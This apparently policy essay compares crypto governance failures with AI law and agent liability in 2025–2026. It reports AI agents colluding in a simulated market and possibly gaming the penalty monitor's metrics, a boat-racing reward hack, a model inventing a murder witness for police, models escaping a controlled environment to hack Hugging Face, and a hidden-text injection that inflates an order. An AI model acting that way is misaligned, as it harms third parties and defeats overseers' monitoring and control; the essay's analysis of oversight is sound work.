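A safety lead works only if the agents are trying to cooperate. Agents that work for competing owners may gain by breaking a rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied this in a simulated market with two products and two firms, each run by an AI agent. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. The firms collude if each sells only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, which gives each firm a monopoly.

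The experiment follows an earlier one whose parameters show why this is tempting. If the firms together sell $Q$ units of a product, its price is

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

and a unit costs $40 to make for one firm and $50 for the other. When both firms sell both products, and each picks the best quantities it can given the other's, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. When they divide the market, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. Collusion is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm.

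The researchers ran the market 90 times without rules, 90 times with a written ban on collusion in each agent's instructions, and 90 times with penalties. In the last version, a program watched for signs of a divided market, issued warnings, took fines out of profits and could suspend a firm. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum. A fine deters if

$$\text{chance of a fine} \times \text{size of the fine} \geq \text{gain from collusion}$$

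With $1,800 at stake, the smallest fine is $630, which offsets the $356 gain if the chance of being fined is at least 56 percent. The largest fine offsets it if the chance is at least 20 percent.

| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 45 of 90 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 40 of 90 |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5 of 90 |

The difference between 45 and 40 could be due to chance. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it. The penalties lowered the average score for all three models and all three mixed pairs, but this took 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or fine.

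The result probably overstates how well the penalties work. The program fined firms for specializing and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. Agents could have learned to keep those numbers low while colluding in some other way, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list among the limits of their work. The agents also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so part of the improvement may have come from the reminders. The experiment also used fairly small models in a market with only two firms.

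The program in this experiment enforced public rules automatically, with no appeal to a judge, so a defender of "code is law" could cite it as support. But people chose those rules by trying several versions and keeping the one that worked best. The program could also monitor every sale and take money from any firm. Outside a simulation, somebody would need legal authority to do that, and a firm that had specialized for an innocent reason would want a hearing.

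### Who pays for a mistaken order

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed its terms.

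Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent to buy two boxes of printer paper and spend at most $100. A box costs $45. The agent orders 20 boxes for $900, and the shop does not accept returns, so she has spent $810 more than she wanted to.

She probably owes the shop the full price, because it received an ordinary order and had no way to know about her limit. American courts can release a buyer from a mistaken order if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, but a seller would have no reason to question an order for 20 boxes of paper.

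Singapore's highest court considered mistakes by programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. The exchange canceled the trades, but the court ruled for the customer. Because such a program does exactly what its programmer set it to do, the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote it, and found that he had not been planning to profit from anyone's mistake. That approach fits a language model badly, because the people who built it did not have any particular order in mind.

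The woman could also ask her bank to reverse the payment. American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the bank can argue that she authorized the payment by giving the agent her card. It is unsettled whether an agent that exceeds its owner's limit still acts with her authority. If she had paid in a stablecoin, she would have no card issuer to ask for a reversal.

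Next she might turn to the company that sold her the agent. Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more. If she had paid $20 a month for three months, such a clause would leave her at least $710 short. She would have a better case if the company had advertised a spending limit that its software was supposed to enforce.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. In the United States it generally does not cover purely financial losses, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover an AI agent's unwanted order of paper.

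Small changes to the story could change who pays:

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent turned "2" into "20" | The customer |
| The shop's page gave the wrong price or quantity | The shop |
| The agent ordered 2,000 boxes for a small apartment | Unclear; the shop should perhaps have suspected a mistake |
| The seller of the agent had promised a firm $100 limit | The seller of the agent, if its contract does not prevent this |
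| Hidden text on a website told the agent to order more | The fraudster, if anyone can find him; otherwise unclear |

A business that uses an agent to deal with customers is in a weaker position than the woman, because it chose the agent and the customers did not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

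The law is least settled when an agent harms someone who has no contract with anybody involved. The victim would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. Courts have not decided how closely a careful person should watch an agent that takes hundreds of steps. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and the user may have written the instructions, so each can blame the others. A draft bill in Congress would make developers liable for some of these harms.

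Criminal law is also hard to apply here. A person who invents an eyewitness account for the police can face prosecution, but these offenses generally require the accused to know the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew in July that there was a report.

An agent with its own wallet and an anonymous owner would be even harder to hold accountable. When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, it could at least deliver the court papers through the DAO's chat box and name two of the token holders. Someone cheated by such an agent could find its address, description and reviews in an ERC-8004 registry, but not necessarily the name of anyone to sue.

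## The fight over AI law in 2025 and 2026

Courts have barely begun to decide who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger, but legislators are already regulating the companies that train the models. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most powerful models, but Congress had not. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Several AI companies say they want a law of this kind, though they don't always support the specific proposals.

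### What binds developers now

The European and state laws use computing power to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses a "systemic risk", but it is too small to count as a frontier model in California.

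| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Largest fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
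| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendments | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU also has lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois law as another that covers safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

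Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A developer that learns to train equally capable models with a fifth of the operations could fall below California's threshold without making its models any safer. The state laws also define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. If a model helped a hundred criminals kill one person each in separate crimes, the deaths would not meet that definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out the words "single incident".

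A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine for one violation is about $1 million. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California's law gives the state no power to approve a model before its release.

### Washington and the states

For most of 2025, the main federal argument was over whether to block state AI laws. The House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's version made federal broadband money conditional on compliance, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to block the state laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, President Trump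 ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

The administration changed its approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months and then began to take them seriously. Officials soon began influencing model releases. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model widely in July, after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress treats this as de facto government approval of new models. Unlike a licensing law, the arrangement had no published standard that developers could use to contest a refusal or that the public could use to question an approval.

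Congressional drafts repeatedly included provisions to override state law. Bullock called the June draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for developers with another override. By December, the three leading proposals all left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

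### Three ways to stop a model

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they would stop a model in different ways:

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what grounds | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Licensed private verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | The developer lacks approval to release it | Independent verifiers |
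| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, in part to remove its override of state law. Under the July version, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order required a full written finding and lasted 90 days, and renewing it required a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations were crimes.

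The July bill also made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected developers from the kind of informal pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6, at least when officials cited such a risk.

METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much the legal grounds for blocking a model matter. METR judged the risk probably low but the company's evidence inadequate. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the models would have stayed in use, because the Secretary could hardly have found an imminent catastrophe based on that review. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, the regulator could have withheld approval until the evidence improved. Licensing handles uncertainty better, but an overcautious or understaffed regulator could keep a safe and useful model off the market.

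In FRONTIER's July version, verifiers had to judge whether precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if the developer could credibly claim $20 billion in benefits. The people who benefit may not be the ones who would suffer the damage, and the developer would supply many of the estimates.

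The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three and is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would let evaluators test a model before a company used it, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

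The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Philadelphia police, who received an invented murder tip from one of Anthropic's models, seem to be such a third party. The woman whose shopping agent ordered 20 boxes of paper probably would not be one, because she chose to use the agent. FRONTIER's July version fined developers but otherwise preserved generally applicable law, so a victim would still have had to prove negligence or another existing claim.

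Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued in her office's November release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that "no industry gets to police itself". But most of the SAFE draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If it became law in March 2027, developers could go on policing themselves in most respects until September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, then declared about three months later that its threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met.

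None of the three is likely to pass soon. Bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Meanwhile, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Developers who ask for a law

AI companies were asking for regulation well before 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. But OpenAI opposed a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Legislators passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next round of state bills proposed more transparency and less liability.

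The requests became more urgent in 2026. In July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if they later needed to, but did not ask for a pause. Whitesides helped write a bill in response that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. This would help a government decide when to slow development, but would not give it the means to do so.

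OpenAI proposed its own federal framework, with outside assessments, conditions on selling to the government and liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the assessments could be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It adds that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are roughly five frontier companies to check. It also objects that OpenAI's plan reduces liability to a single principle, although liability would attach consequences to breaking the other duties.

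Anthropic's draft bill caused it more trouble. The company had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to have a license, and it let the government block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. FRONTIER's July version let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model would keep running while the court decided.

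The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the passage. The reply addresses one complaint but not the other two.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

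### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. The leading companies could therefore support strict rules in public, knowing that the rules would also keep out competitors.

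Most of the laws and bills guard against this by exempting small companies. California's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. The July version of FRONTIER required outside verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending.

Amodei's waiting period would not obviously protect his company from other frontier developers either. If Anthropic reached some level of ability four months before a rival and both had to wait 90 days there, Anthropic would still resume four months before the rival. A developer that the law did not reach, perhaps abroad, would gain 90 days on both. This is a reason to want an international agreement, and it makes the proposal a poor way to dominate the market.

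The charge of capture is stronger against the October draft. A single federal law is convenient for a company that would otherwise answer to several states, and this one would have replaced some state duties while making it hard for the government to block a model. The draft did poorly on the test that fits the crypto statutes, which is whether a measure relaxes a duty without replacing it with a comparable one. But its most vocal critics were safety advocates who thought it demanded too little, while Sacks thought Amodei demanded too much. The term "capture" covers both complaints, even though they call for opposite remedies.

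In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomes the companies' "clamoring for regulation" without accepting the rules they drafted. He wants independent monitors inside every developer, including those that would not volunteer.

### Money from both sides

Some in the AI industry had been funding political opposition to state laws for a year. The super PAC Leading the Future wanted a single national framework in place of the states' separate rules. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and by early 2026 said it had raised $125 million. Its largest donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife, Anna.

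Leading the Future borrowed much of its approach from Fairshake, crypto's super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's biggest donors, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake adviser, helps lead Leading the Future. Both groups work through separate affiliates for Republicans and Democrats, and both run ads on issues voters already care about, even if those issues have nothing to do with crypto or AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Its affiliate attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Even before the election, other state legislators could see that sponsoring an AI law might draw similar attacks.

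AI's critics, unlike crypto's, had a large company on their side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead the network. So a company that would be subject to the rules was paying to elect people who would write them, although it wanted more regulation than its opponents did.

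Candidates backed by AI money had mixed results in the spring primaries. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won renomination with more than $1 million in support from the network Anthropic funds. In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Molly White judged that the AI industry, like the crypto industry, lost the midterms. Within a month of the election, members of Congress had proposed the strictest AI bills so far.

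The two camps are also closer than their spending suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December Brockman joined Sam Altman in calling for standards to keep people "in control of the future". A donor can want federal standards and still pay to defeat the legislator who wrote a state law. In the same newsletter, Hashim and colleagues say they expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent in 2026.

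### Asking a court to stop development

Several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November rather than wait for Congress. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

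California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. A private plaintiff must first show that the practice cost it money or property. Since a 2023 ruling by the state's highest court, an organization may be able to meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the practice.

Proving that the practice is unfair will be harder. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies know of a serious risk, but many lawful businesses are risky. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered this danger when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than ban development. The nonprofits could reply that requiring a company to describe a risk does not permit the company to take that risk.

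Even a judge who agreed with the nonprofits would have to define an "advanced" model and supervise the ban, and the order would bind only the five defendants. The nonprofits are also asking a court to fit old laws to new conduct before the harm they fear has happened, which prosecutors in the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno cases struggled to do after the money was gone. The suit could still be useful without an injunction, because if it survives the first motions to dismiss, the nonprofits can demand internal documents about risks that the companies have so far described in their own words.

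## Which crypto patterns are likely to recur with AI

We should expect a crypto failure to recur in AI only if its cause is also present there. TerraUSD collapsed because holders could exchange it for a second token that lost value with every exchange. No AI product works like that, so we have no reason to expect a run like Terra's. The DAO lost its money because a program carried out instructions with a gap that its developers had not noticed. People also give AI agents instructions with gaps, so similar losses are likely.

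Six patterns appear across the crypto cases. The table gives each pattern's cause and how likely it is to recur with AI agents, which may be cheap and anonymous, and with model developers, which have offices and lawyers.

| Pattern | Cause in crypto | AI agents | Model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating written rules as everything their authors meant | Programs acted before anyone could interpret them | Likely, but milder | Less likely |
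| Having no agreed emergency power until a crisis | Nobody had settled who could stop the system, or when | Likely where several companies' agents work together | Has already happened |
| Formal independence that hides concentrated control | Voters depended on a few people with the knowledge, code or computers | Likely if agents vote for people | Very likely |
| Checking what is easy to audit while losses come from elsewhere | Code is easier to check than staff, suppliers and passwords | Very likely | Likely, though two companies have begun to address it |
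| Leaving nobody answerable | Anyone could run a service without a name or assets | Likely for agents with their own wallets | Unlikely |
| Seeking law late and on the industry's own terms | Companies first hoped to avoid the law, then had money to shape it | Late law is likely | Self-serving terms are likely, lateness less so |

### Incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. If a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties probably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, drafting costs money, a court could not verify some of the facts, or they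 would rather settle a question once they know more.

Similar reasons apply to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions while it learns. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score more by circling through the same targets and never finishing.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare a robot with a human mover. Each earns a reward for every box carried across a room, and neither has been told what to do if a vase is in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward does not cover vases. The mover walks around it because she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Courts, customs and reputations supply these unwritten terms of her contract. The two researchers conjecture that any robust way of making AI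 do what people want will also have to draw on such outside sources.

Programmers who put a deal into a smart contract give up most of this help. Other Internet wrote that "all contracts are incomplete, but smart contracts are especially so." Many digital artworks, for example, had a built-in royalty for the artist on each resale. Traders avoided paying it by putting the artwork inside another contract and selling that contract instead. Two new marketplaces adopted the trick, and OpenSea, the largest, then made royalties optional to compete.

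When a contract has a gap, somebody still has to decide what happens. The power to decide is called the residual control right, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes work by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore on who should hold it. Suppose patients let a company use their medical records, and five years later the company thinks of a use nobody had imagined. If the company decides, it will probably exploit the records. If the patients decide, the company must ask all of them about each new use, and they will tire of answering. A trustee could decide for them, but might have interests of its own.

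Under "code is law", the right to decide what the code left open went to whoever found the gap first. This let The DAO's attacker and Avraham Eisenberg each decide what happened to other people's money.

AI agents raise the same question. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a user can own an account while the platform controls how an agent may act through it. For instance, a railway could refuse to let a customer's agent book her ticket. The paper compares leaving that choice to the platform, giving it to the user, and a system of certified delegation.

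### Enforcing rules and making them

In November 2016, four months after Ethereum's fork, Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguished enforcing rules from making them, two jobs that blockchain enthusiasts had treated as one. *The blockchain paradox* (Lehdonvirta, 2016) starts with two strangers who want to trade. The buyer is tempted not to pay, and the seller is tempted not to ship. Courts and banks can enforce the deal, but they can also overcharge or abuse their position. A blockchain can enforce the deal without them, but people still write and change its rules. In Bitcoin, the most influential of these people were a small team of developers and the heads of a few mining pools.

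Lehdonvirta thought the option to switch to a competitor would protect blockchain users poorly, because everyone wants to be on the network that everyone else uses, and the coins on the losing side of a split may become worthless. The alternative is to make the rule-makers accountable, for example through an elected board. The problem, which he called the governance paradox, is that users who already trust a board to make the rules could also let it enforce them with conventional technology, without a blockchain.

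Lehdonvirta was right that blockchains would need people to govern them, as Ethereum's fork had just shown and Arbitrum's council later confirmed. His conclusion that people would then have no use for a blockchain looks too strong, because they can trust an organization with one decision without trusting it with all of them. Holders of USDT trust Tether to redeem their tokens but still keep those tokens on public blockchains, where anyone can receive a payment at any hour without a bank account.

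The distinction between enforcing and making rules also applies to AI. A payment card can enforce an agent's $100 limit perfectly, but someone still has to decide who may raise the limit. Similarly, even if software reliably blocks dangerous answers, someone has to decide which answers are dangerous.

### Written rules and unwritten meanings

Limits on AI agents can take effect as fast as a smart contract. If a shop lets its agent approve any refund request under $100, a customer who wants $900 can get it by making ten requests for $90.

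The language model inside the agent is better equipped than a smart contract, or the robot that broke the vase, because it has learned many unwritten rules from human writing. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, calls machines "superb receivers" of contracts that people have written and argues that the law should use them in this role. It argues that contracts machines will write are less promising, because there may be no human intention behind the words.

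But a model can know an unwritten rule and still break it. The mover would have to pay for a broken vase, but an agent loses nothing by breaking one. Any recent model can explain why inventing a murder witness is wrong, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 invented one in a message it sent to the Philadelphia police.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through contracts so that nobody has to depend on the agents' benevolence. The proposal avoids crypto's mistake as long as ordinary contract law applies to the contracts, because a judge can then supply missing terms and hold a person liable. It would repeat the mistake if companies took a signed contract as proof that an agent would behave.

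AI developers are less exposed to this problem because people apply their safety frameworks and can notice when a rule has missed the danger it was meant to cover. But developers can also protect themselves by keeping to a rule's literal wording, as Anthropic did when it wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" but did not say how close it might be to that figure.

### Deciding who can stop the system

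The DAO had no usable off switch, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can shut the model down at any time. In 2026 the United States had not settled who could order a company to shut down a model, or on what grounds.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it. War on the Rocks reports that public access to one of the models, Fable 5, returned on 30 June, and calls for a permanent review agency with emergency powers designed for the purpose. Spencer Fane's *When the Models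 Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) adds that the government negotiated the model's return and missed its own deadline for writing a framework.

Some legislators want to write emergency powers into the rules, as Arbitrum's founders did. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, on 23 July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that the bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down certain powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

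Older industries have also had to decide who can stop a dangerous operation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how California rewrote its safety standard for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one. An AI company could similarly let any engineer who sees something alarming recommend a shutdown, and give a named person on duty the power to order it.

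AI agents, like refineries, also need a planned shutdown sequence, because stopping them carelessly is dangerous. If a company halts an agent halfway through the payroll, half the staff may go unpaid, and if it then restarts the agent, the other half may be paid twice. When the agent has passed work to agents at three other companies, each company can stop only its own. The pattern has already recurred with developers and is likely to recur with agents as more companies connect theirs.

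### Independence on paper

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to make the decision happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the distinction to AI systems and the people who oversee them, and it also applies to crypto. Token holders had formal authority over their DAOs, while a few delegates and programmers understood the proposals. OpenAI's board had formal authority over Sam Altman in 2023, but the employees and Microsoft could rebuild the company without the board.

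The cause applies even more strongly to AI developers than it did to DAOs. According to Allen and colleagues, a vote on a blockchain directly changes the code, but for AI models that run off the blockchain "this link is broken". People have to retrain the model or switch it off, and they may refuse. An outside assessor also needs information that only the company has.

Unlike bZx's founders, AI developers do not claim that nobody is in charge. But a board, trust or assessor can still mislead the public if it looks able to overrule the executives and has never had to try. An assessor reduces that risk when it says openly what it could not see, as METR does.

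AI agents could concentrate power in DAOs in a new way. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, describes low participation and concentrated power as well-documented failures of DAOs and considers AI agents as a remedy. Each member would have an agent that reads every proposal and votes according to the member's wishes. But in *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, a newsletter from the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues warn that whoever controls the underlying model would ultimately control the outcome.

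Suppose 1,000 members have one vote each, and 600 of them use agents built on the same company's model. A proposal is about to fail 550 to 450. If an update to the model causes 60 of those agents to switch from no to yes, the proposal passes 510 to 490. This can happen with full turnout and no vote buying, and the members may never learn why their votes changed.

### Auditing the code and losing the keys

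Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, compared 23,818 problems that crypto auditors had reported since 2022 with 218 actual attacks, which cost about $7.76 billion:

| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic errors, code quality and input validation | 37.6% | 3.8% |
| Stolen private keys, phishing and social engineering | Negligible | 43.9% |

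Beyer's abstract gives the last figure as 49.6 percent, but the losses he lists for these causes come to 43.9 percent of the total. Without the Bybit theft, their share would be about 31 percent.

*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and records earlier audits in 68 of them. In 46 of those 68, the attack came through something that no auditor had been asked to examine. These 46 cases made up 94.4 percent of the losses, or 72.1 percent without the two largest thefts, one of them from KelpDAO. In the 20 cases where an audit had covered the weak spot, the median gap between audit and attack was 18 months.

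None of this proves that audits fail. Simple coding errors may cost so little because auditors catch them. Gattermayer and colleagues studied only projects that had suffered an incident, and fewer than half of the attacks Beyer counted hit a project with a public audit. Beyer and two of the three researchers in the Gattermayer study work for security firms, one of which sells reviews that go beyond the usual scope. Still, the figures suggest where extra money would help most. If a project has a 4 percent chance each year of a disastrous bug and a separate 4 percent chance of losing its keys, its total risk is about 7.8 percent. An audit that halves the risk of a bug lowers the total to 5.9 percent, but even a perfect audit can't bring it below 4 percent.

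People tend to neglect what they can't easily measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may be better.

AI developers face the same temptation. A company can easily publish and compare test scores, but outsiders struggle to judge how well its staff monitor a model in use. Testing can also cause trouble, as when Anthropic's evaluations sent Claude onto real websites. The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to look beyond test scores, so those companies may do better than crypto projects did. Most businesses that buy agents have no such assessors and are likely to rely on a single agent's score. Single-agent scores were a poor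 guide to how teams of the same agents treated sepsis patients.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Crypto made it easy to run a business that no court could find, and AI agents can now hold crypto wallets. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators did not expect software to carry out transactions without human involvement when they wrote the rules for cryptocurrency.

Researchers have proposed ways to link each AI agent to someone who can be held responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent to the people who made or used it, so that a victim knows whom to sue. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another, which is hard when the same model runs as thousands of copies. To solve both problems, the article proposes the "A-corp", a company owned by people and run by AI systems that could hold property,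 make contracts and go to court in its own name.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level registry for AI agents. The lowest level gives an agent an identifier. The second requires a fuller description of the agent and offers legal protections in return. The highest also requires the agent's backers to post a bond through a smart contract and accept a dispute procedure. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents.

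A bond would help most with ordinary mistakes. A $10,000 bond would cover 12 mistakes like the order for 20 boxes of printer paper, which cost the customer $810 more than she intended. But losing $10,000 won't deter somebody who can steal $1 million through an agent. Dishonest owners also have no reason to register, so the registry would work only if shops and banks refused to deal with unregistered agents.

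Model developers can't disappear in this way. A court can find OpenAI or Anthropic easily, even if it then struggles to divide the blame.

### Asking for law and paying for it

After regulators sued them, the largest crypto companies pressed for a statute and then spent heavily on elections to influence who would write it. AI companies have copied this spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that tech leaders had put $50 million into Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes separate state rules.

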